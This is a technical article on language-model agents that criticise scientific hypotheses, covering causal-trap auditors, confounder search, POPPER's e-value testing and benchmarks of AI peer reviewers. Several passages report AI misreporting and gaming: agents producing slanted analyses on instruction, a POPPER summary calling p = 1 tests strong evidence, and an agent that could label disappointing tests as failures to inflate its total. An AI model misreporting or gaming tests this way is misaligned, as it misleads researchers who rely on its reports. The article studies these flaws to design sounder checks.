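The auditor noticed most traps but often mislabelled them. When it diagnosed confounding, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 45% for colliders and 33% for selection bias. Confounders and colliders need opposite treatment, so a wrong label can make the generator's correction worse than the original mistake. A judge should therefore ask for the causal arrows behind the label, stated as a claim that someone can check, such as "Both the exposure and the outcome affect hospital admission, and the data include only admitted patients."

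Chang and Geng also tried a version in which the auditor named the trap and the models had to draw a causal graph before answering again. Accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed for two other models and fell by 2.2 for GPT-4o. The models failed to correct about half of the errors that the auditor detected, and they abandoned between 21% and 32% of their correct answers. The paper reports a sample of 1,000 stories per model and margins of error of three points. But all these accuracy changes are multiples of 1/226, and the paper elsewhere mentions a subsample of 226. The test probably used that subsample, which would make the margins about twice as wide.

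A sterner tone didn't help overall. Compared with polite criticism, authoritative criticism led to 34 more corrected answers but 49 more spoiled ones. Whether the audit did more good than harm also depended on the judge. It corrected more answers than it spoiled for four of the five models when GPT-4o was the judge, but only for Llama when GPT-5.2 judged the same answers.

Naming a specific variable isn't enough either, because it may be in the wrong place on the causal graph. Xiang and colleagues asked each model for three possible unmeasured confounders per study and described all the suggestions as plausible. For a study of smoking and pulmonary fibrosis, all four models suggested exposure to dust at work and genetic predisposition, both worth checking. But Claude also suggested chronic respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so adjusting for it could remove part of smoking's effect.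 For a study of Alzheimer's drugs, Gemini suggested how consistently patients took them. Adherence comes after the prescription, so it can't be a common cause of the prescription and survival. Step 4 of the procedure would have excluded adherence, and also respiratory disease unless it began before the smoking.

The answer also depends on which model the builder asks. In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) had four medical models suggest confounders for the effects of heart drugs, using Taiwanese insurance records. For one treatment, the four final lists had only diabetes and high blood pressure in common. Two of the lists included gout. Combining the lists would give the critic more candidates to check, but agreement between models that learned from similar medical texts is weak evidence that a candidate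 is a confounder.

### Plausible confounders and statistical scores

If models produce plausible but doubtful confounders, a builder might use statistics to choose among them. *VIGOR+* (Zhu, 2025) tried this on records of American twins who weighed less than 2,000 grams at birth, to study whether being the heavier twin reduces the risk of dying within a year. A language model proposed a hidden confounder and guessed its value for each baby from the recorded information. A statistical model then measured how much these values improved its fit to the data, and the language model used the result to make another proposal.

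The first proposal, placental efficiency, was medically plausible but improved the fit by only 0.002, less than the variation between runs. The second, genetic susceptibility, improved it by 0.0045. The third, the quality of prenatal care, improved it by 0.0112 and passed the threshold of 0.01. Adjusting for prenatal care also moved the estimated effect on mortality from −0.0092 to −0.0055, close to a published benchmark of about −0.0050.

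Zhu concludes from the first round that a confounder can sound right and still add almost nothing statistically, which is a useful warning. But the third round shows that relying on the statistical score can lead to the wrong variable. The procedure accepted prenatal care as a confounder and rejected the placenta. Twins share their mother's prenatal care, so it can't explain why one is heavier than the other. The placenta could, because one twin may receive more nourishment.

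The scores also can't replace a measurement. Nobody measured placental efficiency or the quality of care. The language model inferred both from data the statistical model already had, so a better fit may only mean that the language model repackaged those data in a convenient form. Testing the suspicion about the placenta would require records of placentas.

Lee and colleagues measured success by the width of the confidence intervals. For one treatment, the average width fell from 0.260 to 0.133 over three rounds of suggested confounders, which they interpreted as less bias. But interval width measures precision, and a precise estimate can still be biased. In the registry example, including ten times as many people would make the interval much narrower without reducing the bias. A critic rewarded for narrow intervals or better fit would learn to suggest variables that predict the outcome,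 whether or not they are confounders.

### Leaving the checks to programs

A language model can also suggest what to check while a program runs the check. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) takes this approach with HypAgent, a system that searches a large table for variables that affect a given outcome. The model proposes candidate variables, and a program ranks them by how much of the still unexplained variation in the outcome each accounts for. The system then tests whether the top candidate's link to the outcome differs between groups, looks for confounders among the variables strongly associated with that candidate, and recalculates the link after adjusting for them. If the link disappears, the system doesn't accept the claim.

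The tables are artificial, so the right answers are known. Their variables come from real datasets on subjects such as health and finance, but the outcomes follow 351 mechanisms that the researchers planted. Some variables are decoys that correlate with a real cause but have no effect of their own. To score a claim, an evaluator sets the supposed cause to different values in the hidden model and measures how the outcome changes. The evaluator also does not run any comparison restricted by a consequence of the supposed cause. A critic could apply the same rule to any analysis once it has the causal graph.

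HypAgent found 51% of the planted mechanisms, and 47% of its distinct claims held up under intervention. The figures were 39% and 31% for Claude Code, a general programming agent, and 33% and 18% for a language model that couldn't run code. Ranking variables by their correlation with the outcome produced almost no correct claims, partly because a claim also had to give the size of the effect to within 10%.

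The close examination stage mattered most, since removing it lowered the share of correct claims by 31 percentage points. But this stage also works out thresholds, subgroups and effect sizes, so the ablation doesn't show how much the search for confounders contributed. For 119 of the 172 mechanisms it missed, HypAgent identified a relevant variable but got the shape or size of the effect wrong.

The rule for finding confounders can also mistake a mediator for a common cause, since either may be strongly associated with the candidate. Adjusting for a mediator could make a real effect disappear, and the system would then discard a true claim. Correlations alone can't establish whether an adjustment is right, so the critic should supply the causal graph, and the program should not adjust for anything the graph marks as a consequence of the supposed cause. The important confounder may also be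 missing from real data, in which case more than half of the claims such a system accepts could easily be false.

### Auditing a finished study

Sometimes the critic has only the written study. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a critic for studies that use difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed elsewhere. The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. ARGUS checks whether the study reports adequate evidence for this and ten other requirements, such as that no other policy began at the same time.

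ARGUS found 8 of 11 errors planted in a short invented study, compared with 2 for a keyword search. Simpler prompting did better. A single prompt covering all the requirements found 9, and a separate prompt for each requirement, with the whole study attached, found all 11. ARGUS missed three errors because it first searches for relevant passages and gives no rating if it finds none. All three were deletions of evidence, so there was no passage to find.

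ARGUS was too harsh on real papers. Two annotators rated five economics papers on the same 11 requirements and resolved their disagreements. ARGUS rated 33 of the 55 combinations of paper and requirement, and 25 of its ratings were harsher than the annotators' and none were milder. It gave no rating for the other 22, though both annotators had found relevant evidence for 19 of them. Most of the overly harsh ratings came from cases where the search returned a barely relevant passage and ARGUS treated the evidence as missing from the paper.

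Zhang and colleagues then lowered those ratings from high to medium risk, which raised the number that matched the annotators' from 8 to 25 of 33, but a critic that always answered "medium" would have matched 26. The problem remained with a newer model. With Claude Opus 4.8 in the same system, ARGUS flagged the sound version of the invented study in 18 of 22 comparisons.

None of the real papers evaluated a climate policy in the narrow sense, and five papers are too few to estimate an error rate. Critics should still be designed to avoid the cause of the harshness. A critic should use different labels for "the study contains no such test" and "the search found no such test", and only the first should count against the hypothesis. Even then, the objection is about reporting, since the trends may have been parallel in a study that didn't test for it. A study can also report a parallel trends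 test that was too weak to detect a difference.

### Selection among analyses

Selection can also happen after the data are complete, when someone runs several analyses and reports the one that worked. This practice is called p-hacking when the aim is a p-value below 0.05. If there is no real effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of producing such a value, and 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the chance is lower, but even a few analyses can raise it well above 5%. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that flexibility in four ordinary choices, such as which outcome to report and when to stop collecting data, could raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 61%.

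A critic can report a null result that doesn't contradict the original finding, as happened with Fa and Culjak's two agents. Agent B reported no link between vitamin D and depression, but its test was too imprecise to contradict agent A's estimate. Even if that estimate had been exactly right, the test would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant link.

GPT-5.2 wrote the agents' prompts, which specified much of this in advance. Agent A had to use the survey's weights, which correct for some groups being more likely to be sampled, and adjust for income, education, body weight and several other variables. Agent B had to ignore the weights in its main analysis, adjust for little more than age and sex, and restrict the sample, for instance to richer or better-educated people. Each agent could try one other defensible analysis if the first didn't give the desired answer. The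 experiment therefore shows that agents will carry out and justify a slanted analysis when told to, but not how often they do so without being asked.

Some of the permitted choices introduced selection effects. Agent B could exclude the people with the highest depression scores, which removes part of the outcome under study. Agent A could exclude people who take antidepressants, which could create the link it was looking for. Suppose people who often see a doctor are more likely to get both antidepressants and vitamin D. The depressed people left in the sample would then tend to be those who avoid doctors, and they would have less vitamin D for that reason. An epidemiologist reading quickly might accept either exclusion, so requiring choices to be "defensible" isn't enough without a causal graph.

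Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard for claims that agents help produce without an experiment. Attempts to refute a claim before publication would include checks for confounding, selection, measurement error and arbitrary analysis choices. They want journals to require a package that reruns the analysis, and reviewers to have agents try to refute the main claim. They cite POPPER, a system that runs a series of falsification tests while controlling the Type I error rate, as evidence that this is feasible. They would treat any such claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

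The standard addresses the generator's freedom to choose its analysis, but not the critic's. A critic told to refute a claim can drop the weights, shrink the sample and report that the effect has disappeared. A judge should therefore uphold a null result only if the critic fixed its analysis beforehand and the interval excludes the smallest effect that would matter. Agent B's result would be unsettled under that rule.

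An automated loop can also select among analyses without any slanted instructions. VIGOR+ kept proposing confounders until one passed a threshold, and HypAgent picks the candidate with the highest score out of many. Both are reasonable ways to search, but the winning score is partly luck, and the same data can't show how much. The simplest remedy is to let the generator explore one part of the data and keep the rest where neither it nor the critic can read it. A program then runs the final analysis once on the hidden part. Splitting the data reduces statistical power, and it doesn't correct for confounding or for how people entered the survey, since both parts share the same flaws.

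When the dataset is too small to split, the loop can run a multiverse analysis, which tries every reasonable combination of exclusions, adjustments and outcomes and reports all the results. Agents can do this with little human effort. The combinations should come from the causal graph. If half of them adjust for a collider, the spread of results will reflect the bad analyses more than the hypothesis, and a critic could make a sound finding look fragile by adding more bad analyses.

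## Deciding when a hypothesis has survived

Even a loop that chooses every analysis in advance will accept too many false hypotheses if it keeps testing each one until a test supports it, for the same reason that p-hacking produces false positives. If each test has a 10% chance of supporting a false hypothesis by luck, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent tests will support it.

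The same thing happens with a single growing dataset. If researchers check a useless drug ten times at equal intervals while patients join the trial, at least one check gives a p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes that deciding to collect more data after an inconclusive result also breaks the usual guarantee, unless the analysis corrects for it. The standard corrections need a plan for the checks, which a critic doesn't have if it invents each test after seeing the last result. Such a critic needs a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the testing stops.

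### Betting against the null hypothesis

The test e-value, which is unrelated to the confounding E-value, is such a measure. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect, for instance that a gene has no influence on a protein. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the e-value as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true.

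The gambler can stake everything again on the next test, so successive e-values multiply. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and gamblers who start with $1 and stop when they reach $10 will have at most $1 on average. So at most 10% of them can ever reach $10, however many tests they bet on and whenever they stop. This is Ville's inequality, which, according to *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), controls the false positive rate at every point in time. A loop that accepts a hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α therefore has a Type I error rate of at most α.

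P-values don't multiply this way. Two p-values of 0.3 have a product of 0.09, which looks like some evidence although neither result is surprising. As *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains, an ordinary p-value can also lose its guarantee once earlier results influence the testing. But if a p-value is valid given everything that came before, a simple formula turns it into an e-value:

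e = 0.5 / √p.

When the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of 0.5/√p is 1.

| p-value | e-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0025 | 10 |

A p-value above 0.25 therefore lowers the running total. A single test needs p = 0.0025 to multiply the total by ten, which is 40 times stricter than the p = 0.1 that would be enough if there were only one test. Two tests with p = 0.025 each also multiply it by ten, as do five with p = 0.099 each.

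### How POPPER works

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that uses this method to test hypotheses written in ordinary language against large databases.

1. A design agent reads the hypothesis, descriptions of the available tables, and the earlier tests with their p-values. It proposes a new test, then criticises and revises its own proposal.
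2. A relevance checker, which is a separate model call, scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis and discards weak proposals. In the published runs, tests that scored 0.8 out of 1 passed and tests that scored 0.6 did not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code, chooses a statistical method and reports one p-value.
4. A program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies the running total by it.
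5. If the total reaches 1/α, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum.

The design agent works from table descriptions to keep it from choosing a test because the data already show the right pattern. Huang and colleagues say it sees only short descriptions and the names of rows and columns, though its prompt also mentions example rows.

One of their examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal each other. With α = 0.1, the total has to reach 10.

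| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between ZAP70's protein and others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlated activity of ZAP70 and the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Variants that change ZAP70's activity and also affect the pathway | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Rare ZAP70 variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

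Huang and colleagues report a final total of 30.78, and rounding explains the small difference. But they give no p-value or total for round 3, and their final total requires counting that round as 0.5. They write that POPPER only records a failed test and moves on, which would have left the total at 61.5. In another published run, the execution agent couldn't carry out a test, reported a default p-value of 1, and received an e-value of 0.5. The same thing probably happened in round 3.

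Counting a failed test as p = 1 is the safer rule, because an agent could otherwise call a disappointing test a failure to keep it from lowering the total. If it did so whenever p was above 0.25, each round would multiply the total by 1.25 on average, even if the null hypothesis were true. After five rounds, the limit on the error rate would rise from 10% to about 31%.

### What the guarantee assumes

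POPPER's guarantee that it will accept at most 10% of false hypotheses depends on three assumptions:

- If the hypothesis is false, none of the tests has anything to find. A test that can succeed for some other reason breaks this assumption.
- Each p-value is valid given everything the agents already know. They therefore have to choose each test without having seen its data, either in an earlier round or in training.
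- The decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

A program can enforce the stopping rule. The other two assumptions depend on language models' judgment, and two of the published runs show how the models can violate them.

In one run, POPPER accepted the hypothesis that the gene LCP2 regulates interleukin-2. The execution agent first printed a shortened list of genes, didn't find LCP2 in it and concluded that the table lacked the gene. That mistake halved the total. The agent found LCP2 in the same table three rounds later. The next two tests after the mistake gave p = 1 and p = 0.094, which left the total at 0.41. The last test, of whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere, gave p = 0.00008 and raised the total to 22.7.

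Many genes are more active in immune tissues without regulating interleukin-2, so this test can succeed even if the hypothesis is false. For this reason, the design agent rejected the same kind of test for another gene, RAB39A. The execution agent had also printed LCP2's activity in all 54 tissues, from highest to lowest, before deciding which three to call immune. Its choice of blood, spleen and a line of immune cells is sensible, but the p-value assumes that the agent chose them without seeing the numbers.

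The hypothesis about LCP2 is true according to the reference data, so the benchmark counts this run as a success. But POPPER's summary for the user describes the first two tests as showing a strong correlation and significant interactions, even though both had p = 1.

The run on the gene GRAP2 breaks the second assumption. All four tests used the same table of gene activity, and three of them measured the correlation between GRAP2 and interleukin-2 in slightly different ways. Their e-values were 2.84, 1.17, 2.99 and 2.11, and POPPER multiplied them to get 20.9, which counts the same correlation several times. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* gives averaging as the alternative for e-values that depend on one another. The average here is 2.28, far below 10.

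Language models are trained on many papers that use public databases, so a design agent may choose a test because its model has partly memorized the result. Leaving the data out of the prompt can't prevent this.

### How often POPPER was right

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses. One, DiscoveryBench, has 86 hypotheses from published research in six subjects. The other two are about genes that may regulate the immune proteins interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. For these two, they took the true answers from an experiment that switched genes on or off in human immune cells. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data to remove any real association. POPPER could run up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and up to five on the gene hypotheses.

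All the models date from 2024. The table gives the Type I error rate and then the power, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
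| A coding agent without POPPER's procedure | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance, but POPPER's tests meet neither condition. Without the relevance check, POPPER accepted about a third of the false hypotheses about genes, so its error control depends heavily on a language model's rating of each test's relevance. Those ratings are imperfect, because when three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests by the same standard, they found 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker.

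POPPER's error rates are close to the 10% limit, but they should have been far lower. If every p-value had been valid, the e-value rule would have accepted only about 1.0% of false hypotheses within three tests and 1.8% within five. The measured rates are between four and ten times as high, so many of the p-values must have been wrong, or the tests must have broken the assumptions in some other way. The total stayed near 10% despite these errors because the formula is strict.

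A weaker model can make more mistakes than the formula can correct for. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. With o1, the error rate was only 3.1%, but the power fell to 33.6%. Anyone who changes the model therefore has to measure the error rate again, because the formula's guarantee doesn't hold when the p-values are invalid.

Huang and colleagues also gave nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians two hypotheses each, half of them true. The experts' error rate and power were similar to POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. Nine true and nine false hypotheses are too few to show that the experts and POPPER perform equally well. If one had accepted five of the nine true hypotheses and the other only one, the difference still wouldn't have been statistically significant (p = 0.13).

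o1 sorted 128 failed POPPER runs by cause, and people agreed with 93% of the labels they checked. The most common cause, in 36% of the runs, was a misread p-value, for example one that the agent should have recognised as invalid. Another 28% involved tests too weak to be conclusive, and 17% involved tests that could succeed even if the hypothesis was false. In a run on RAB39A, for instance, the design agent planned to look for variants linked to interleukin-2, but the execution agent looked up variants linked to RAB39A's own activity in one type of white blood cell and found a tiny p-value that had nothing to do with interleukin-2. The analysis covers only runs with a wrong final answer, so it leaves out runs like the one on LCP2, where a faulty test led to the right answer.

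### Whether newer models compute valid p-values

POPPER might do better with current models, which write better code. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested the step the guarantee depends on most. It collected 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine, each with a dataset, a question and a reference analysis that experts had checked. An agent had to choose the statistical method, compute the p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

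On the 203 easy tasks, GPT-5.4 made the right decision 92.9% of the time. On the 222 hard ones, which need more careful models or contain traps such as outliers, it was right 58.3% of the time, even though there are only two possible decisions. In 30.5% of the hard trials, it both made the right decision and got a p-value close to the reference. The definition of "close" is fairly generous, since if the reference value is 0.04, anything from about 0.011 to 0.05 passes.

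In one case, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme data points but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and reported a strong link between a tumour's purity and its number of mutations. A rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to extreme values, found no significant link.

Miao and colleagues also trained a small open model on artificial tasks with known answers, and rewarded it mainly for accurate p-values. It made the right decision in 65.8% of the hard trials, and in 33.0% its p-value was also close to the reference. A p-value that differs from the reference can still be valid, because statisticians can reasonably disagree about methods, and GPT-5.4 is no longer the newest model. But a builder shouldn't assume that an agent's p-values are good enough to multiply. It is safer to let the agent choose from a short list of methods, and have a program check each method's requirements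 and compute the result.

### What POPPER refutes

Each test in POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, for example that ZAP70 has nothing to do with interleukin-2, rather than the hypothesis under review. When a test succeeds, the evidence for the original hypothesis grows. Karl Popper wanted scientists to look for results that would count against a theory, but POPPER's tests look for results the hypothesis would explain and measure how surprising they would be if it were false. This is a legitimate way to gather support for a hypothesis, but a critic's job is to try to refute it.

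POPPER also has no way to reject a hypothesis. A total that stays below 10 means only that the evidence is insufficient, but the prompt for the final summary instructs the model to answer "False" in that case. With a power of 58%, POPPER would give that answer for 42% of true hypotheses about interleukin-2.

A loop can use e-values to reject a hypothesis if the hypothesis includes an expected effect size. Suppose the hypothesis is that a supplement lowers depression scores by at least 1 point, and a trial finds a reduction of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.35. This result is 26 times as likely if the supplement does nothing as if it lowers scores by exactly 1 point. The ratio is an e-value against the hypothesis, and it passes the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate. With a standard error of 1 point, the ratio would have been only 1.5 and the hypothesis would have remained unsettled,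 as it should after an imprecise result like agent B's.

### What shuffled data can't show

Huang and colleagues' false hypotheses were easier to recognise than most false hypotheses in science. Shuffling a column removes all its associations, including those caused by confounding. For example, two genes may both be active in blood because blood contains immune cells, although neither regulates the other. Their activity is correlated in the real table, so POPPER could easily accept a false claim that one regulates the other. Shuffling removes the correlation that could mislead POPPER.

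The error rate therefore measures how often POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the data contain no association. A version that treated every confounded association as causal could get the same score. Shuffling also makes anything the model has memorized about the real data useless, so the error rate can't show how often memorization influences the choice of test.

A better measurement would include false hypotheses whose variables are strongly correlated for a known reason. These could come from planted mechanisms with decoys, like those used to test HypAgent, or from genes that are highly active in immune cells but had no effect on interleukin-2 when experimenters switched them off. Fa and Culjak add that POPPER has only worked on static databases, so it can't carry out an experiment that would tell such explanations apart.

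### What an acceptance is worth

The probability that an accepted hypothesis is true depends on the proportion of generated hypotheses that are true, as well as on power and the Type I error rate. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At POPPER's power and Type I error rate for interleukin-2, the loop accepts 58 of the true hypotheses and about 74 of the 900 false ones, so 44% of the accepted hypotheses are true. If 500 of the 1,000 had been true, it would have accepted 290 true hypotheses and 41 false ones, and 88% of those accepted would be true.

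Accepting a hypothesis multiplies the odds that it is true by the test's power divided by its error rate. For POPPER, this ratio is 58.0/8.2, or about 7. The table applies this rule to several versions, assuming that 10% of the hypotheses tested are true.

| Version, on the interleukin-2 set | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Accepted hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER with o1 | 10.8 | 55% |
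| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.1 | 44% |
| Fisher's method | 3.0 | 25% |
| No relevance check | 2.6 | 23% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.1 | 11% |

The version with o1 finds the fewest true hypotheses, but the hypotheses it accepts are the most likely to be true. That suits a laboratory that can run only a few experiments. All these figures are optimistic for real data because the error rates exclude confounding. If confounding raised POPPER's error rate to 30%, only 18% of the hypotheses it accepted would be true.

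Hypotheses that POPPER doesn't accept are only slightly less likely to be true than they were before testing. If 10% of hypotheses were true at the start, about 5% of the unaccepted ones are true, and if 50% were true at the start, 31% of the unaccepted ones are. Discarding them all would therefore lose many true hypotheses when the generator produces a large share of good ones.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the Type I error rate doesn't keep false discoveries rare. They suggest two remedies for large batches but tested neither. One is to divide α by the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses and α = 0.1, each needs an e-value of 1,000.

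The other remedy is the e-BH procedure, which limits the average share of false hypotheses among those accepted. The loop ranks the e-values and accepts the top k if the lowest of them is at least the number of hypotheses divided by kα. With 100 hypotheses and α = 0.1, accepting ten requires e-values of at least 100. GRAP2's total of 20.9 would be enough only if at least 48 of the 100 hypotheses had totals that high. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that the procedure works regardless of how the tests depend on one another, but each e-value has to be valid. A loop that uses e-BH shouldn't stop testing a hypothesis when its e-value reaches 10, because it would then rarely collect enough evidence to accept any hypothesis in the batch.

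### What a failed attack is worth

A critic that does try to refute the hypothesis produces another kind of record, a list of attacks that failed. Suppose an attack would defeat the hypothesis with probability d if it were false, and with probability f if it were true. Surviving the attack multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by

(1 − f) / (1 − d).

If a critic rejects 50% of false hypotheses (d = 0.5) and 10% of true ones (f = 0.1), surviving an attack multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 1.8. This raises a 10% chance of being true to about 17%. If d is also 0.1, the factor is 1, and survival is no evidence that the hypothesis is true, no matter how severe the attacks sound or how many the hypothesis survives.

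Surviving ten attacks is also weaker evidence if the attacks share a weakness. Ten attacks with a factor of 1.8 each would raise the odds more than 300-fold if they were independent. But if one model designs all ten and none tests how people entered the survey, all ten will miss a selection effect. The values of d and f have to come from testing the critic on hypotheses already known to be true or false.

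### Rules for stopping, rejecting and reporting

These rules follow from the arithmetic and from POPPER's mistakes. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Before the first test, write down α, the smallest effect that would matter, the maximum number of tests, and the result that would lead to rejection.
2. Log each test before running it, including the exact groups, exclusions and statistical method. If the test then gives no p-value, enter p = 1. Allow a repair only for an error that stopped the code before anyone, including the agent, saw a result.
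3. Multiply e-values only if each test uses new data. If several tests use the same data, fix their number beforehand, average their e-values, and multiply the total by the average once.
4. For every test, ask the relevance checker to describe a world in which the hypothesis is false and the test still succeeds. If it can describe a plausible one, don't let the test count towards acceptance.
5. Stop and accept when the total reaches 1/α, or the e-BH threshold for a batch. Acceptance means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The hypothesis then goes on to the search for confounders and selection effects if it hasn't already been through it.
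6. Stop and reject when a judge confirms a counterexample to a universal claim, when the judge upholds an objection that defeats the claim, or when the evidence against the smallest effect that would matter reaches its own threshold.
7. If the tests run out first, label the hypothesis "unsettled". New data can reopen it, and the total continues from where it stopped.
8. Report every test in order, with its data, p-value, e-value and the running total, and include those that failed to run. Report every attack that the hypothesis survived together with its chance of success if the hypothesis were false, or write "unknown". Have a program produce this table from the log. If a language model writes the summary, put the table above it.

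## Testing the critic on known errors

A builder can estimate a critic's error rates by giving it material whose errors are already known. Most published tests use research papers rather than bare hypotheses, because papers are plentiful and it is easy to put a mistake into one. The test has six steps:

1. Collect papers or hypotheses from the critic's field, preferably newer than its model's training data, so that the model can't remember the originals.
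2. Plant errors in copies of them, and record the type, place and severity of each. Keep one copy of each without planted errors.
3. Run the critic on all the copies without revealing which are clean.
4. Match its objections to the planted errors. The share it found is its detection rate.
5. Have a judge decide which of its objections to the clean copies are false flags.
6. Repeat the test with the same model and a one-sentence prompt, to see how much the rest of the system adds.

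Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used almost this design on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They planted misreported citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics and general issues, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each type had a subtle, a clear and a blatant version. They spread these twelve errors over three copies of each paper and left a fourth copy clean. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so they planted 357 errors in total. In one copy, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140 in the abstract, while the body still listed 14. In another, a cited upper limit on cosmic-ray energy became a lower limit.

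### Mistakes in the planting

A planted error may turn out to be a harmless change, and a critic that rightly ignores it loses points. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one model to plant mistakes in papers from eight fields and another to remove harmless changes. They then checked 40 of the remaining mistakes by hand and judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous.

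Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers, but the models did so well at first that the test was useless. He had to make subtler errors, partly by deleting text.

Severity labels are guesses about how easy errors are to find, and they need to be checked against the results. In Zubeldia and colleagues' machine-learning papers, the systems found an average of 71% of the "subtle" general issues but only 45% of the "clear" ones. The subtle issues included typos such as "affect" for "effect", which are easier to spot than a method that doesn't match the results.

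Models planted the errors in both Nguyen's and Zubeldia's studies. Models may tend to plant the kinds of mistakes that models notice, so the detection rates may be too high. A builder can reduce this risk by having specialists write some of the errors, or by recreating mistakes from published corrections.

Planting an error, such as a wrong sample size in an abstract, also doesn't necessarily make the hypothesis false. To estimate how often a critic rejects false hypotheses, the builder should plant errors that remove the support for the hypothesis. For the vitamin D hypothesis, the builder could adjust for a collider, or replace a real cause in artificial data with a decoy that only correlates with the outcome.

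### Mistakes in the scoring

Matching objections to planted errors is the easier part of scoring, because the judge has an answer key. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies as judges, and all three agreed on 93.5% of the decisions. The researchers found no sign that the judges favoured reviews written by models from their own family. One researcher made the decisions for one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly high.

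Judging false flags is harder because unaltered papers contain errors of their own. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. The checker reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of them, and most of the reported mistakes that people checked were real. A builder who counts every objection to an unaltered paper as a false flag will therefore badly underrate a good critic.

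The judges in Zubeldia's study agreed much less when they had no answer key. The correlation between any two of them was at least 0.90 when they matched objections to a key, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they judged general objections to clean copies. No person checked the verdicts on false flags. For mathematical objections, the judge was a module of SKEPTHICAL, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues had built and were also testing. If the module misreads an equation, it may make the same mistake in both roles. SKEPTHICAL's false-positive rates, 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning, may therefore be too low.

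These false-positive rates are the share of a system's objections to clean copies that the judges called false. The chance that a sound paper gets a false objection can be higher. For example, GPT-5.5 with a long prompt made 69 objections to the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and the judges called 9 of the objections false, a rate of 13%. If each of those 9 was about a different paper, 60% of the papers got a false objection.

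The rate can also rise when the number of false objections falls. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 made 12 false objections out of 131, a rate of only 9%. A critic can lower its rate in the same way by adding many safe remarks. Someone building a loop that rejects hypotheses needs to know what share of sound hypotheses the critic would cause it to reject.

Most tests include too few sound hypotheses to measure how often a critic wrongly rejects them. A critic that rejects none of 15 sound hypotheses could still have a true error rate of 18%. It would have to accept 59 out of 59 before the builder could be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

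### What the model, the prompt and the tools contribute

The table covers some of the twelve systems in Zubeldia's study. It shows the percentage of planted errors each one detected, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning. The long prompt contains almost 6,000 words of instructions taken from SKEPTHICAL. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
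|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
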